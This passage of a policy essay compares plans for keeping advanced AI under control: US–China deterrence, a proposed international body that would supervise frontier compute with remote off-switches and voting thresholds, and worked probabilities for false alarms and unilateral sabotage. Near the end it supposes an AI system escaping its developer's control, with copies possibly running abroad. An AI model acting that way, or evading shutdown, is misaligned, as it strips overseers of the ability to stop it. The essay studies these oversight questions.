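Mazarr prefers to remove the reason for attacking. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no government will face a single moment when it must act or be dominated. The United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI, stay roughly level, and disperse and harden their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also favours a more resilient AI industry over one that rivals can easily disrupt.

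If progress is gradual, Mazarr's plan reduces the fear of sudden domination better than MAIM does. The plan does much less about loss of control, since gradual progress could still produce a system nobody can stop. Dispersing data centres and hardening them against a foreign attack would also make them harder to inspect and to switch off together.

Barnett and Scher rate a world of threatened sabotage (MAIM) "Mid" for the risk of losing control and "High" for war. They rate their preferred option, an off-switch and halt, "Low" for both. These ratings come from advocates of a halt, and the "Low" ratings assume that governments manage to set one up. MAIM's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on governments doing so.

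### An international body and three ways to stop it

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence is meant to keep the threat of intervention while making it less necessary. States would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources and move most of the world's frontier computing power into a few sites under its supervision. The organisation would develop advanced AI there, monitor how members used it and stop development if the AI could not be made safe.

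Its structure would at first resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six European countries set up in the early 1950s. A strong executive could take decisions quickly, national governments could block some of them, and a parliament could dismiss the executive. Several other parties could stop the computers as well:

| Power | Who may use it | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a violator's access to the most advanced models | The organisation | A fairly small share of members |
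| Cut off its access to all advanced models | The organisation | A larger share |
| Reduce its access to computing power generally | The organisation | Broad agreement |
| Pause AI development | Member states, even if the organisation objects | A large minority |
| Switch off computing sites remotely | Member states | About 30 per cent of members, perhaps more |
| Attack computing sites in an extreme case | Any state with the means | None |

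The proposal's author worries that whoever ran such an organisation could become a tyrant. Governments would therefore appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and the organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as safety research and defence. If someone captured it anyway, member states could vote to switch off its computers. If they failed, a single state could attack the sites, which would be in remote places so that fewer people would die.

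The low threshold for the remote switch is the most useful idea here. Under the consensus rule in MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could protect its own dangerous project. With 20 members and a 30 per cent threshold, any six could stop the project. The two large powers might dislike the low threshold because six small countries could turn off nearly all their advanced AI. Six allied countries could also use the switch to extract concessions. The switch would depend on chips that governments can disable remotely, and no such chips are on sale.

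The author wants France, Britain and other European states to bring in reluctant powers by warning early that they may intervene against anyone who develops very advanced AI outside a cooperative system. The warnings would be deliberately vague about when they would intervene. Market restrictions and sabotage would come first and missile strikes last. The author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. That doubt seems justified, because Europe could easily lose the American cooperation that the organisation needs if it threatens the United States.

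The author also claims that members would have no rational reason to cheat, since the other members would probably catch them and cheaters would lose access to the best AI. But the same proposal cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed about 40,000 people in breach of a treaty. Western intelligence learned the programme's true size only from defectors.

### Does a unilateral fallback help a joint switch?

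A possible attack makes staying out of a shutdown more expensive. In the previous section's example, a state facing no penalty gained 2 units by keeping its AI on while others stopped. If an attack would cost it 20 units, it would comply as long as it thought the chance of an attack was above 10 per cent:

2 ÷ 20 = 10%

But the state could also prepare. Suppose that spending 1 unit on hardening its data centres would reduce the damage from an attack to 5. Its gain from staying out would fall to 1, so the chance of an attack would now have to exceed:

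1 ÷ 5 = 20%

Hardening is costly, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but in this example the threat must still be twice as believable to work. Hiding the computers would weaken the threat further, and computers hidden from attack would also be hidden from the inspectors of a joint shutdown. Threatening sabotage as a fallback to enforce the agreement could therefore reduce the number of chips the agreement covers.

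A mistaken warning is the larger problem. Suppose that each of the 20 members wrongly votes for the remote switch in 5 per cent of false alarms. If they judge independently, at least six will do so in only about 0.03 per cent of them. Now suppose that five members can attack on their own, and that each is cautious enough to do so in only 1 per cent of false alarms. The chance that at least one attacks is:

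1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

The unilateralist's curse applies to missile attacks as well as to licences. The attack is about 150 times as likely as the mistaken vote, even though each government is more reluctant to attack than to vote. If all the governments followed one shared judgement half the time, the probabilities would be much closer, at about 2.5 per cent for the vote and 3 per cent for the attack, but members could still turn the computers back on after a mistaken vote.

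A state would also be most tempted to resort to sabotage when the others had rejected its warning. If the warning was false, the others would have voted correctly, and the attack would undo their decision.

The members could limit this danger by agreeing that nobody may attack unless enough members have voted to use the collective switch and the target has refused to comply. The threat would still discourage holdouts, and a captured organisation could not block it, because the votes belong to states. A frightened government could break the rule, but it would have more trouble finding allies because it would be defying the other members' declared judgement.

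Another way to make threats safer, Abecassis suggests, is to tie them to something easier to see than research progress, such as the building of advanced chip factories or large concentrations of AI chips. A government could then respond months or years before anyone was close to superintelligence, and would have less reason to act on a rumour. But such a red line would also prevent a good deal of harmless AI development.

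### One uncertain alarm

Suppose American analysts notice that a Chinese company has doubled the number of chips at one site and that its best-known researchers have stopped publishing. The company may have begun fully automated AI research, or it may be building a national cloud service. Such signs are genuine in 1 case out of 100. The analysts raise the alarm in 90 per cent of genuine cases and 5 per cent of innocent ones. The chance that this alarm is genuine is then:

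(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

Under MAIM, the president has to decide how to respond to a warning that is probably wrong. Sabotage that was certain to work would be worth attempting if being overtaken by China seemed more than about 6.5 times as bad as the consequences of the attack. If the sabotage had only an even chance of working, being overtaken would have to seem more than about 13 times as bad. A president who believes that national survival is at stake might conclude that either threshold had been met.

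The president could ask Beijing for an explanation through the new incident channel but could not check the answer. There would be an 85 per cent chance that the suspected project was just a cloud service. Covert interference could escalate the dispute, even though it looks like a cautious first step. If China discovered it, Chinese leaders would have to guess whether the Americans wanted to slow one project or were preparing a larger attack. They might retaliate against American data centres and move their own projects somewhere less visible.

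Under the multi-sovereign proposal, monitors can check what the chips are doing if the organisation supervises the site. If that cut false alarms from 5 per cent of innocent cases to 0.5 per cent, about 65 per cent of the remaining alarms would be genuine. The United States would need five other governments to vote with it to switch the site off while inspectors investigated. If they found only a cloud service, the company would have lost a few days of work.

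If the site is secret, the organisation has no monitors there and can't cut off its computers. The members can still vote to disable the chips, but this works only if the chips contain a working remote switch that Chinese engineers haven't removed. If the chips can't be disabled, the president faces the same choice as under MAIM. The evidence would be somewhat stronger, since a company building an ordinary cloud service would have no reason to hide it from the organisation, but the danger of war between nuclear powers would be just as great.

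Suppose the company has lost control of an AI system and Chinese officials know it. They would benefit from telling other governments quickly, because copies might already be running abroad. Under either proposal, telling them could lead to an attack on the site, so the officials might keep quiet and try to fix the problem themselves. An agreement could reduce their fear of attack by forbidding attacks on any site whose government has reported the accident, shut the site down and let inspectors in.
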